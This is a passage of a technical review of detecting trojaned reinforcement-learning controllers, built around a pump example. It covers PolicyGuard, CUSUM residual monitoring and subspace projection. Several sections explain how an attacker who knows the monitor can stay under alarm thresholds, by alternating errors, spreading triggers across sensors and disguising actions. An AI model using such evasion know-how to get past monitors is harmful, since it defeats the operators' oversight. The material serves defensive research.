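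A defender can also sample actions from the policy. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) do this in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* for robots that learned from human demonstrations. At each step, their monitor draws a batch of planned action sequences, sorts the values of each action component into bins, and computes the entropy, which is 0 if all the samples fall in one bin and grows as they spread out. They prefer entropy to variance because a robot may have two equally good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The monitor adds up the entropy over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if the total exceeds a threshold and the observations also look unfamiliar. The threshold changes during the run, and they calibrate it on successful runs.

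Across five tasks, the monitor flagged 92% of failed runs but also 35% of successful ones. It was built to predict ordinary failures, in which the policy's uncertainty is high. A trojan with a fixed target may well make that uncertainty unusually low, so a defender would also have to watch for abnormally low entropy.

None of this works if the controller returns a single action, because every sample in a batch is then the same valve position and the entropy is always 0. Such controllers are common. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, observe that developers usually train a random policy but deploy a deterministic version of it. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give reliability, safety and traceability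 as the reasons. In *Exporting models*, the export guide for the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, the file the buyer receives takes a set of readings and returns one action.

Dividing the valve's range into forty slices doesn't restore the missing information, because the slice in use has a probability of 1 and the others have 0. If clean runs use a slice in a fraction q of their steps, the drift for a step in that slice is about 1/(2q), so the score measures only how rare the valve position is. If the tank is often full and clean runs open the valve fully in 5% of steps, the trojan scores 10, while a slice that clean runs use in 2.5% of steps scores 20.

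The defender can create a spread of outputs by adding noise to the readings and querying the controller several times. STRIP, an older defence for image classifiers, does something similar and treats an output that hardly changes as a sign of a trigger. With the narrow pump trigger, the valve position would instead change abruptly, because most of the noisy copies would fall outside the trigger's bands.

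### Scoring the readings and the action together

PolicyGuard needs only the readings and the action at each step, so it can monitor a controller with a single output. When the trojan acts, the pump's readings are all ordinary. A fully open valve is also ordinary in itself, but it is unusual at a level of 0.57, where the clean rule sets the valve to 0.35.

The defender first records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each in a clean environment. At each step t of an episode, a recurrent network combines the readings and action xₜ with its previous memory hₜ₋₁ to produce hₜ, a list of numbers that summarises the episode so far. Another small network turns the final memory into a summary of the whole episode.

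A Gaussian process then learns to predict the episode's final reward from these summaries. This is a statistical model that returns a prediction together with a variance, which is small near the training data and larger far from it. The model measures the similarity of two summaries h and h′ as

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2γ²)

where γ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Suppose the model has a single training example and a noise variance of 0.01. At a distance of 0.1γ from the example, the variance is 0.02. At a distance of γ it is 0.64, and at 3γ it is almost 1, the value for a model with no data at all. As Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, set out, the variance depends on where the training inputs lie and not on the outputs recorded there. The rewards affect PolicyGuard's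 score only by shaping the summaries and the similarity measure during training.

The program learns a few hundred representative points and compares each new step with those, because comparing it with millions of recorded steps would take too long.

While the controller is operating, the run is unfinished, so there is no episode summary yet. Guo and Huang complete the run with recorded data. For example, at second 180 of a 200-second pump run, the program would append the last 20 seconds of a recorded clean run to the 180 real steps. It would repeat this with other recorded runs, compute the variance at second 180 each time, discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results, and average the rest. Performance was best with more than 64 recorded endings.

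The memory hₜ depends only on the past, so the different endings change only the part of the variance that comes from the episode summary. The joins may be physically impossible, for example if the tank level drops from 0.57 to 0.40 in one second. Such joins occur with both clean and triggered steps, so they probably add noise to the scores without favouring either kind.

At one step per second, 20,000 full episodes would take 46 days to record and, by the earlier estimate, would contain about 32 triggered seconds. In an exact Gaussian process, a single matching example would reduce the variance from 1 to about 0.01, so the trojan would look familiar. If a few hundred points represent all four million steps, probably none of them would represent the triggered steps specifically, so the approximation may help the defender.

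### Results on simulated bodies

Guo and Huang report an average AUROC of 0.856 on three Atari games where the trigger is a patch in the observation, and 0.859 on four two-player games where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. STRIP did better on the Atari games, with 0.900, but it needs the action probabilities. Only the two-player games have continuous actions:

| Game | *PolicyCleanse* | SHINE | PolicyGuard |
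|---|---|---|---|
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 0.617 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| Run-To-Goal-Humans | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.896 |
| Sumo-Humans | 0.708 | 0.816 | 0.881 |

SHINE was slightly better in the ant race, but it works only after the run ends. PolicyGuard's result for this race is less certain than the others, because a separate test with triggers of 5 to 20 steps gave values above 0.85 for the same game.

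The test was demanding in that it used only the first four steps after the trigger. The simulated bodies needed at least ten consecutive bad steps to fail, so an alarm within those four steps would leave time to intervene. But the test may have been too easy in another respect, because the triggered steps came from trojaned policies and the ordinary ones from clean policies. A monitor could therefore score well partly by recognising which policy was acting. This was probably not the main reason for the results, because PolicyGuard did equally well against coded trojans, which behave the same as the clean policy when untriggered.

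Random noise added to the observations had little effect up to a magnitude of 0.2, but performance fell significantly beyond that. It fell more in the ant race and You-Shall-Not-Pass than in Pong and Breakout, which Guo and Huang attribute to the different networks that process images and numerical readings. On the pump's scale, 0.2 would be a tenth of a sensor's full range, far more noise than a healthy sensor should produce.

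False alarms are a greater obstacle. Against Q-Inception, a newer attack on Atari games, PolicyGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps. At that rate, a pump controller that acts once a second would set off about 8,640 false alarms a day. PolicyGuard also doesn't specify what to do after an alarm. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action, but with this many false alarms, the monitor would often override the controller when nothing was wrong.

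### Whether triggered steps have to look unfamiliar

PolicyGuard includes a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean ones. The paper first uses a bound from Lederer and colleagues showing that the variance at a point is small when many training examples are nearby. This explains why clean steps get low scores, but it does not show that triggered steps get high ones, because the bound is only an upper limit.

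The proof for triggered steps assumes that the summary of a triggered step lies farther from the representative points than the summary of a clean step does. This is almost all of what a defender would want the theorem to prove.

Even with this assumption, one step of the proof does not follow, namely that a summary less similar to every representative point must have a higher variance. Suppose there are two representative points with a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A clean step has a similarity of 0.8 to both, and a triggered step has similarities of 0.75 and 0.5. If the learned uncertainty at the two points is negligible, the clean step's variance is 0.33 and the triggered step's is 0.28, even though the triggered step is farther from both points. The triggered step lies almost on the line through the two points, where the model's extrapolation is less uncertain. The conclusion does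 hold if triggered steps are very far from all the points, since the variance then approaches its maximum.

The learned summaries determine whether unfamiliar inputs end up far from familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network trained together with a Gaussian process tends to map unfamiliar inputs onto familiar ones, because the training objective rewards this. In one image test, such a model distinguished familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. Constraining the network to approximately preserve distances raised the AUROC to 0.959. Another model without the constraint still reached 0.876, so the collapse is not always complete.

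Guo and Huang train their networks and Gaussian process together and describe no such constraint. Their plots show triggered steps well separated from clean ones, and the AUROCs confirm that the assumption held for most steps in these games. For the pump, a summary trained to predict reward might discard water temperature and vibration, which hardly affect the reward. The monitor would then have to rely on the mismatch between valve and level. Like the activation detector, it could also flag the pressure safety function.

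A trojan made of plausible actions leaves less of a mismatch for a monitor to detect. The attack GoBA makes a robot arm pursue the attacker's goal when a certain object is in view, through movements that each look normal. *TMT* fits several monitors to clean runs of three tasks and tests them against this attack on seven others. STRIP caught 4% of the triggered runs, the detector ReDiffuser caught 15%, and the part of Römer and colleagues' monitor that flags unfamiliar observations caught 5%. When the clean runs used for fitting covered all the tasks, the same three caught 80%, 69% and 70%, with false alarms on 3% to 4% of clean runs.

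Part of this gap comes from the thresholds. STRIP's AUROC was about 0.94 in both cases, so it ranked most triggered runs above clean ones on the new tasks too. But the threshold from the old tasks was too high to catch these runs. A pump monitor calibrated in winter could fail the same way in summer. However, in a small test on a real robot arm, a simple novelty detector caught every triggered run on two new tasks without a false alarm.

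### An attacker who knows the monitor

Guo and Huang also tested attackers who have a copy of PolicyGuard, in Run-To-Goal-Humans and You-Shall-Not-Pass. The attacker adds noise to the policy's normal actions until the actions' variance matches the typical value for clean steps, about 0.035. The attacker then trains the policy to take these disguised actions in response to a random sequence of the opponent's moves.

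The trojan did not work at poisoning rates up to 40%, including the usual rate of 20%. Above 40% the trigger began to work, but the policy won far fewer games when the trigger was absent, and the variance of triggered steps rose well above the clean level. In these two games, the attacker could not get an effective trojan, a good policy and a low score at the same time.

In a separate test on Breakout, the attacker disguised the trigger instead of the action, optimising the patch to give the lowest possible variance. The monitor still reached an AUROC of 0.837 after the defender refitted it, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch. Guo and Huang suggest that the patch was fitted too closely to the old monitor, and that the triggered actions soon led to unusual observations anyway.

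The two-player test covers only one way of disguising actions, and only learned trojans. The disguised actions were close to normal ones, which probably made them hard for the policy to learn as a separate response. An attacker can avoid this difficulty by coding the actions into a branch, which needs no poisoned training data. The actions would still have to do harm while staying close to normal. Opening the pump's valve 0.05 further than the clean rule would lower the water by only 1.6 centimetres, but a steering error that small could eventually take a car out of its lane if nothing corrected it.

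## Detecting a change of behaviour over time in a running plant

A monitor that judges each step separately has trouble detecting a command that is only slightly wrong, even if it stays slightly wrong for an hour. Sequential change detection adds up the evidence from many steps. At each step, a program calculates the residual, which is the observed value minus the expected value. It raises an alarm when the residuals have been mostly positive or mostly negative for too long.

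### Adding up small deviations

The most widely used method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. The program divides each residual by its normal standard deviation to get z(t), and then updates a running total that starts at 0:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

The program raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why S differs from a plain sum in two ways. A plain sum wanders further and further from zero even when nothing is wrong, so the program subtracts k at every step to pull it back. The program also never lets S fall below zero, because old evidence that all was well should not delay a later alarm. The best k is half the shift the engineer wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and S starting at zero, successive z values of 0.8, 1.4,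 −0.2 and 1.9 give S values of 0.3, 1.2, 0.5 and 1.9.

Engineers describe such a detector by its average run length, the average number of steps before an alarm. If nothing has changed, this is the average time to a false alarm, and its inverse is the false alarm rate (*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, 2017). If the residual has shifted, it is the average detection delay. The table converts run lengths to time for a controller that acts once a second. The values for h = 5 come from published tables, and those for h = 12.9 come from Siegmund's approximation, as given by Bourazas.

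| Shift in the residual | k = 0.5, h = 5 | k = 0.5, h = 12.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 15.5 minutes | 30 days |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 0.5 | 38 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 1 | 10 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 2 | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |

These figures are for upward shifts only. Detecting downward shifts too requires a second running total, which halves the time to a false alarm (to 7.8 minutes for h = 5).

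A detector that raises a false alarm every quarter of an hour is useless in a pump station. Raising h from 5 to 12.9 makes false alarms almost 2,800 times rarer, while the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only 2.5 times. This is because the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

Suppose the valve commands from the vendor's pump controller normally scatter around the reference rule with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a trojan opens the valve 0.05 further than the controller normally would. With h = 5, the CUSUM detects this in 10 seconds on average. A test that checks each step separately, with the same rate of false alarms, needs a threshold of 3.07 standard deviations and takes 52 seconds on average. For the original pump trojan, which moves the valve 12 to 15 standard deviations away from the rule,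 both tests raise an alarm in the first second.

All these run lengths assume that successive residuals are independent, but a controller's usually are not. A network that copies the reference rule slightly wrongly at a level of 0.57 will repeat the error for as long as the level stays there. Bourazas reports that a detector designed to average 200 steps between false alarms averages only 38 if each residual includes half of the previous one. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each residual from the one before, and to run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. This restores the false alarm rate but weakens the signal, because the model's predictions soon include part of a lasting shift. In this example, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.58 standard deviations, and the delay with h = 5 rises from 10 seconds to nearly 30.

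### Which residual a trojan disturbs

Most work on attacks in industrial plants uses a plant residual, which is the difference between the sensor readings a model of the plant predicts and the readings the sensors report. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual method, in which the model predicts the next readings from the latest readings and commands. If someone opens an inlet valve and the tank doesn't fill, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the signal between them.

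A trojan in the policy does not raise this residual, because the plant still responds to the controller's commands as the model predicts. For example, when the tank level is 0.58, the trojaned pump controller opens the valve fully. The model receives that command and predicts a level of 0.57, and the level falls to 0.57. Urbina and colleagues include a controller that departs from its control law among the possible points of attack, but their experiments cover only attacks on sensors and actuators.

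To catch the trojan, the buyer needs a policy residual, which is the signed difference between the policy's action and that of a reference controller, as used in differential testing. A buyer without a reference could instead accumulate PolicyGuard's scores or the drift scores of Yu and colleagues. The buyer can also track performance, such as the distance between the tank level and its set point.

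| Event | Policy residual | Plant residual | Level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan opens the valve for four seconds | Very large | Unchanged | Barely changes |
| Trojan swings the valve open and shut | Very large, alternating in sign | Unchanged | Barely changes |
| Valve sticks | Unchanged | Shifts | May shift |
| Attacker falsifies the level reading | Unchanged | Jumps or drifts | Can look normal, since it uses the false reading |

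The plant residual is still worth monitoring, although it gives no early warning of an in-distribution trigger. If an attacker has to falsify a reading to set off a trojan, the false value may not fit the plant model, and the residual can raise an alarm before the policy has done much damage.

The plant residual also depends on where the monitor reads the command. In the trojan of Younesi and colleagues, a side network multiplies the wheel speeds after the main network has computed them. When the trojan stops the robot, the residual will rise if the monitor records the main network's output, because that output still commands the robot to move. The residual will not rise if the monitor records the multiplied speeds, because those command the robot to stand still.

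Reinforcement learning research on detecting change mostly looks for changes in the plant and assumes the policy has not changed. For deterministic systems, *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) treats new states or different actions under an unchanged policy as a likely sign that the plant's dynamics have changed. A trojan produces the same signs without any change in the dynamics, so an operator who followed this reasoning would look for a fault in the plant rather than the policy. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more relevant to trojans because it notes that a change in one agent's policy can alter what the other agents observe. In a plant with several learned controllers, a trojan in one could therefore set off performance alarms for the others.

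Residuals cannot reveal a trojan until its trigger appears. Nguyen and Huynh (2026) make this point about worn actuators in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*. If the current policy never uses a weakened joint, the robot's movements follow exactly the same distribution as before, so observing them gives no information about the wear, however long one watches. They therefore send short test movements to each joint. This remedy is harder to apply to a dormant trojan, because the operator would have to know which readings to vary. Warming the water and changing its level to see what the valve does means searching for the trigger again, this time on the real plant.

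### Set points, seasons and new versions

Many harmless changes also shift a residual. If the operator raises the pump's set point from 0.5 to 0.6 but the reference rule still uses the old value, the expected valve position is wrong by 0.5, or ten standard deviations, at every step. A worn valve passes less water than the model predicts, which shifts the plant residual but not the policy residual. A retrained network that opens the valve 0.03 further on average would set off an alarm about every half minute with h = 5.

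The set point is easy to account for because the program can read it. More generally, the engineer can give each operating mode its own baseline and threshold. *State-aware anomaly detection for industrial control systems* (2018) does this with a CUSUM whose thresholds depend on the state of the process.

*SAIN*, by Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues, takes the phases of a plant's work from its control program and learns separate limits for each, because a single set of limits can miss attacks. In their miniature factory, a gripper moves horizontally in some phases and only rotates in others. Limits drawn from the whole cycle allow the horizontal motor to run at almost any position, so an attacker can start it when the gripper should only be rotating and drive the gripper into a storage rack. The system caught all 17 attacks on this factory and a simulated chemical plant, with a false positive rate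 of 2%. An earlier method that ignored the phases caught 5, and one that added time limits caught 6.

Their monitor would need changes before it could watch a trojaned policy. They assume that the control program is correct, and the monitor runs its checks only when an outside system sends a request to change a variable. A policy running inside the controller may never send such a request, so the monitor would have to check every command.

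Separate baselines can also hide a trojan. The earlier trojan wears out the valve by swinging it at certain water temperatures. An engineer who allows for the seasons by learning a separate baseline for each temperature band will record that swinging as normal. Some change detectors learn separate baselines automatically. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes several that store a model or policy for each set of conditions they meet and reuse it when those conditions return. A monitor that worked this way might raise an alarm the first time the trojan acted and then treat the behaviour as familiar. It is safer to take the modes from the plant's operating procedures, and the expected command from a reference rule instead of the network's own history.

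Another way to avoid false alarms is to let the baseline move. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, runs a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8 on the prediction errors of a simulated walking robot's learned model. The detector compares each error with the average of about the last hundred, so slow changes while the robot is still learning do not accumulate. When Yang doubled gravity in three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later, which is 2 to 10 values because the detector takes one value every 100 frames. There were no earlier false alarms, but this is weaker evidence because Yang's comparison runs had only about 400 values before the change, and this setting would average about 19,000 values between false alarms if the errors were independent.

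A moving baseline also misses a slow trojan, because the baseline shifts along with the trojan's changes. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work. The average of the last hundred values lags by about 55 steps, so a residual that grows by less than 0.009 standard deviations per step never exceeds k. For the pump, such a trojan could open the valve from 0.35 to 1 in about 24 minutes. It could do this without a clock by tying the valve to a slowly rising reading, such as the water temperature on a summer morning. A fixed baseline would detect it within the first few minutes.

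The engineer could instead train a network to recognise faults in every mode, but a bought fault detector can itself contain a trojan. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted one in a detector for a simulated power grid by poisoning 10% of its training data. The poisoned detector's accuracy on clean data was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the clean detector. Anyone can inspect a CUSUM on a written rule, because it has two settings and one line of arithmetic.

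### Delay and time to harm

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose a trojan opens the pump's valve fully whatever the level, starting from 0.5. The level falls by 0.01 a second and reaches the lower limit of −0.375 after 88 seconds. The reference valve position at 0.5 is 0, so the first command is 20 standard deviations away from it, and the policy residual sets off the alarm in the first second even with h = 12.9. The plant residual never sets off an alarm. If the level normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.02, a CUSUM on the level error takes 8 seconds to raise an alarm, which is also early enough. A machine that goes from normal operation to a trip limit in ten control steps would not leave this margin. Some delays are also much longer than the average, so an engineer should check how often the alarm would come too late.

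Urbina and colleagues tested attack detection in a room-sized water treatment plant, with a detector that allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm. When an acid pump ignored commands to switch off, a CUSUM caught the attack, but a single-step test missed it. With a simple linear model of the water's acidity, the CUSUM also caught every random attack they tried. They then assumed an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. When the detector used a more detailed linear model, this attacker took less than three minutes to push the pH, without raising an alarm, below 5, where the acid damages membranes and pipes. A nonlinear model delayed this to over five minutes. Both times come from settings that gave a false alarm about every two minutes at best, which no operator would tolerate.

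The results for a water tank were better. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, and needed to hide a difference of 0.3 metres to make the tank overflow. A CUSUM with 170 minutes between false alarms prevented the overflow in attacks lasting 40 minutes on average. Single-step tests prevented it only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The recording of normal operation was 8 hours long, so the figure of 170 minutes is based on about three false alarms.

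These experiments led Urbina and colleagues to judge a detector by the average time between false alarms and the most damage per unit of time that an attacker can do without being caught. A detection rate would be meaningless here because such an attacker always stays below the threshold.

### How much a trojan can do without an alarm

The CUSUM formula limits an undetected attacker to a total z of at most h + nk over n steps starting from S = 0. The attacker can use h only once, and after that z can average at most k per step. Raising h to avoid false alarms therefore allows a larger initial push but doesn't raise the long-run average. Under a single-step test, the attacker can use the full threshold at every step.

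For the pump, k = 0.5 allows a lasting error of 0.025 in the valve position, which moves the water level by 0.8 centimetres. A single-step threshold of 3.07 standard deviations allows an error of 0.15, which moves the level by 5 centimetres. The level moves no further because the residual is the difference between each command and the one the reference rule would give at the current level, so a trojan that stays close to the rule must keep most of the rule's corrections.

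*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) studies such zero-alarm attacks on sensors for a general class of plants. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018), an attacker who alters noisy measurements controls the CUSUM only on average, so they risk an alarm by chance. A trojan can avoid this risk because the policy residual depends only on the readings and the command, and the trojan sets the command exactly. An attacker who knows the reference rule and the threshold can therefore keep S below h with certainty.

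A plant's controller can sometimes undo an attack on an actuator. In Urbina and colleagues' power grid simulations, a controller with an integral term, which keeps increasing its correction while an error persists, eventually brought the frequency back to normal, although the temporary deviation could be large. A trojaned policy is itself the controller, so the plant has this protection only if a separate control loop provides it.

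An attacker can make larger errors by acting intermittently. The smart-grid study describes an attacker who switches the attack on and off to lengthen the CUSUM's detection delay. With h = 5, the pump trojan could open the valve 0.275 too far for one second, follow the rule exactly for ten seconds while S falls back to 0, and repeat. The average error is still half a standard deviation, but the peak is eleven times that. Yu and colleagues' rule for replacing actions is easier to evade this way, because a single normal step breaks the required run of flagged steps.

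A trojan can avoid the limit on the average entirely by alternating the sign of its errors. Suppose it sets the valve 0.275 too high in one second and 0.275 too low in the next. The upward total rises to 5 and then drops to 0, the downward total does the same a second later, and neither exceeds h. The valve moves by 0.55 every second, compared with at most 0.025 under the clean rule. If wear depends on the distance travelled, the valve lasts 84 days, compared with 23 when it swings over its full range.

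The engineer can close this gap by keeping a running total of squared residuals, so that errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Bourazas gives a formula for the amount to subtract from the total at each step, which is 1.85 for detecting a doubling of the standard deviation. In normal operation z² averages only 1, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The alternating trojan adds about 28 to the total every second.

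## Triggers spread across many sensor variables

A running total of the policy residual depends only on the readings and the command, so it works equally well whether a trigger involves one sensor or ten. But it can raise an alarm only after the trojan has acted. Methods that look for the trigger, either before deployment or in the incoming readings, are affected more by how many sensors it involves.

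### How rare a spread trigger is

Suppose the pump trojan activates when k of the ten readings each lie in a band covering 5% of that sensor's range. If the readings are uniform and independent, a random set of readings activates the trojan with probability 0.05^k. The table also gives the number of random queries needed for a 95% chance of activating it, by the 3/N rule, and the average time between chance activations at one step per second.

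| Readings in the trigger | Chance per step | Queries needed | Time between chance activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 9.6 million | 37 days |
| 10 | 1 in 10 trillion | 31 trillion | 320,000 years |

Simulated runs work no better than random queries. If all five readings stay constant during a run, 300 runs have a 0.009% chance of triggering the five-reading trojan, compared with 11% for the original trojan.

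This rarity also makes the trigger harder to activate. An attacker who cannot tamper with the sensor signals has to heat the water, shake the pump and change the inflow at the same time, or wait for these conditions to coincide by chance.

However, a trigger can be rare even if its bands are wide. The original pump trigger uses three bands, each covering 2% of a reading's range, so it covers one part in 125,000 of the input space. A trigger that used all ten readings would be about as rare with bands that each covered 31% of the range. Each reading would then be inside its band nearly a third of the time, so no single reading would look unusual.

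Leakage around the trigger helps the defender more when the trigger uses more sensors. Each reading ranges from −1 to 1, so a band covering 5% of that range is 0.10 wide. If the valve begins to open when every reading is within 0.10 of its band on either side, each band is effectively 0.30 wide, or 15% of the range. The region that affects the valve is then 9 times larger for two readings and 243 times larger for five, so about 40,000 random queries would probably find some effect of the five-reading trojan.

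Ashcraft and colleagues saw this kind of leakage in a grid-world task called Colorful Memory, in which an agent walks down a corridor and chooses between two objects. One trigger was a single colouring of nine wall squares, out of about 10 million possible colourings. The trojaned agents often misbehaved without the trigger, especially when the walls resembled it. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the agents to behave normally when they saw near-copies of the trigger. The 24 trojaned agents they selected for analysis then succeeded in 100% of clean and triggered runs. The agents had discrete actions, but the same training method would work for a valve controller.

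### Searches that prefer small triggers

Inversion methods usually look for the smallest change that sets off the target behaviour, so the result depends on how they measure size. Suppose the tank level is 0.5 and a ten-reading trojan needs every reading to move by 0.1. The clean rule also opens the valve fully if the level reading alone moves by 0.2. A search compares the two changes as follows:

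| Measure of size | Ten readings moved by 0.1 | Level moved by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readings changed | 10 | 1 |
| Sum of the changes | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Largest single change | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The trojan is smaller than the level shift only by the last measure. Neural Cleanse penalizes the sum of its mask entries, so it would favor the level shift. Filters that discard wide candidates, such as SHINE's 5% limit, have the same bias.

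A defender can therefore run a second search that can change every reading by up to 0.1. Within that limit, the clean rule can open the valve only to 0.5 from this starting point, so something else would have to cause the valve to open fully. The optimiser still has to find the right combination of readings, and if the trojan doesn't leak, it has no effect on the valve until all ten readings are in their bands.

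### A robot that responds to two blocks

The best-documented trojan of this kind with continuous actions comes from the TrojAI programme. In the environment, which Ashcraft and colleagues call Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated three-wheeled car must reach a green circle and avoid a red one while blocks move around the floor. The car uses lidar to measure the distance to objects in every direction, and sets the speeds of its two front wheels.

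The trigger is a pair of blocks that each stay at a distance of 0.5 from the car and at a set angle from its heading. When they are in place, the car drives to the red circle. In some training runs, Ashcraft and colleagues moved the blocks with the car and reversed the reward to train this behaviour. They varied the angles between models, and half of the models had two extra blocks on the floor that were not part of the trigger.

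The analysis covered 80 models, half of them clean. The trojaned models reached the green circle in 98% of runs without the trigger and the red circle in 98% of runs with it. The clean models reached the green circle in 99% of runs without the trigger, and went to the red circle in only 3% to 4% of runs with the blocks in the trigger position. Continuous control evidently did not make the attack harder. In a larger set of experiments, 239 of 240 trojaned models reached a 95% success rate, compared with 99 of 741 in a grid world where the trigger was a pattern of lava squares.

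Whether this trigger is in-distribution depends on how much of the past the network receives as input. Two wandering blocks can briefly be in the right places, but they would almost never follow the car around. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that their networks receive input from only one moment at a time, so the blocks' arrangement at that moment is what matters.

They did not test a detector on these models, but they consider brute-force search unlikely to find the trigger because the blocks can take practically infinitely many positions. That is probably too pessimistic for two blocks. A trained network usually responds to approximate copies of its trigger, so a defender can search a coarse grid. With 24 directions and 10 distances, each block has 240 possible positions, which gives 28,680 pairs. A defender could try them all in a simulator, provided the trojan still activates when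 the blocks are off by about half a grid step. With five blocks, there would be 6.4 billion combinations.

The defender should also search over the positions of the blocks instead of the lidar readings, because two blocks on a floor have only four coordinates, however many readings they affect. Similarly, if one cause in a plant, such as a change in inflow, moves six sensors, the search needs to vary only that cause.

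### Checking readings against one another

A monitor that checks each sensor separately cannot detect these triggers, because every reading is normal. Stricter limits mainly add false alarms. If each of ten independent sensors causes a false alarm on 1% of ordinary steps, the monitor raises one on almost 10% of them.

However, physical readings are often correlated, and the defender can check whether they fit together. In the pump, the motor current usually rises with the shaft speed. Express each reading as the number of standard deviations from its average, and call the results z₁ and z₂. If their correlation is ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is

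D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ = 0.95, the speed is one standard deviation above its mean, and the current is one standard deviation below its mean. The numerator is 1 + 1.9 + 1 = 3.9, the denominator is 0.0975, and D² is 40. If both readings are one standard deviation above their means, the numerator is only 0.1 and D² is about 1. When the two readings follow a joint normal distribution, 99% of ordinary pairs have a D² below 9.2. A joint check therefore flags the first pair and accepts the second, while a monitor that checks each sensor separately would treat both pairs the same way.

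This puts the attacker in a difficult position. Suppose the trigger consists of two bands, each a tenth of a standard deviation wide. If the bands are centred on a high speed and a high current, ordinary operation meets the condition about once in 330 steps, or every five and a half minutes, so the buyer's acceptance tests would probably reveal the trojan. If they are centred on a high speed and a low current, ordinary operation meets the condition about once in 70 billion steps, but the joint check catches it every time. (These rates assume normal distributions, which real readings rarely follow so far from the average.)

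An attacker can evade a joint check by choosing sensors that have little to do with one another. The original pump trojan uses tank level, water temperature and vibration, which have no strong correlation for the trigger to break. A joint check will therefore not detect the trigger, even though it is rare.

A trigger can also evade a joint check by spreading small deviations over many unrelated sensors. For ten independent readings, D² is the sum of the ten squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. If a trigger sets each reading one standard deviation from its mean in a chosen direction, D² is 10, which is its average in ordinary operation. A network can still detect this trigger easily by adding the ten deviations with the right signs. In ordinary operation that sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the trigger sets it to 10. A defender who knew the signs could run the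 same test, but there are 1,024 possible combinations.

An attacker can also run the defender's check in advance, as the developers of the traffic-control trojan did. The *CS-GBA* trigger, by contrast, would probably fail that check.

A joint check will sometimes flag ordinary faults. For example, a clogged pump may draw more current while its speed falls. The alarm is still useful, but the operator can't determine from it whether the cause is the pump, a sensor or an attacker.

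### Projecting readings onto their usual directions

Instead of raising an alarm, a defender can remove the unusual part of the readings before the policy receives them. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by projecting the readings onto a "safe subspace":

1. The defender runs the policy in a trigger-free environment and takes one set of readings from each of n runs.
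2. A program computes how the readings vary together and finds the directions of greatest variation, with the variance λ along each.
3. It keeps the d directions with the largest variances and discards the rest.
4. In operation, it removes the discarded directions from every set of readings and passes the result to the policy.

If shaft speed and motor current are the only two readings, they can vary in two directions. In the first, both rise together, with a variance of 1.95. In the second, one rises as the other falls, with a variance of 0.05. If the defender keeps only the first direction, deviations of (1, −1) become (0, 0) and the trigger disappears, but deviations of (1, 1) pass through unchanged. An ordinary pair such as (1.2, 0.9) becomes (1.05, 1.05), so the policy loses a little information. That loss would be important if the policy used the difference between speed and current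 to recognise a clogged pump.

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on the return that the policy can lose, for discrete actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Let V* be the best possible return without an attack, and V the return with the projection in place while the attacker inserts triggers. With high probability,

V* − V ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

Here D is the number of readings, γ is the discount factor, and L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change with the readings. The square-root term accounts for the discarded directions. ε is the error from estimating the directions with limited data, and the number of clean runs required grows in proportion to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

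The limit is informative only if the discarded directions hardly vary. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100. If L is 1 and the discarded variance is 0.05, as in the example with speed and current, the limit on the loss is 2,236. For the limit to fall below 100, the discarded variance has to be less than 0.0001.

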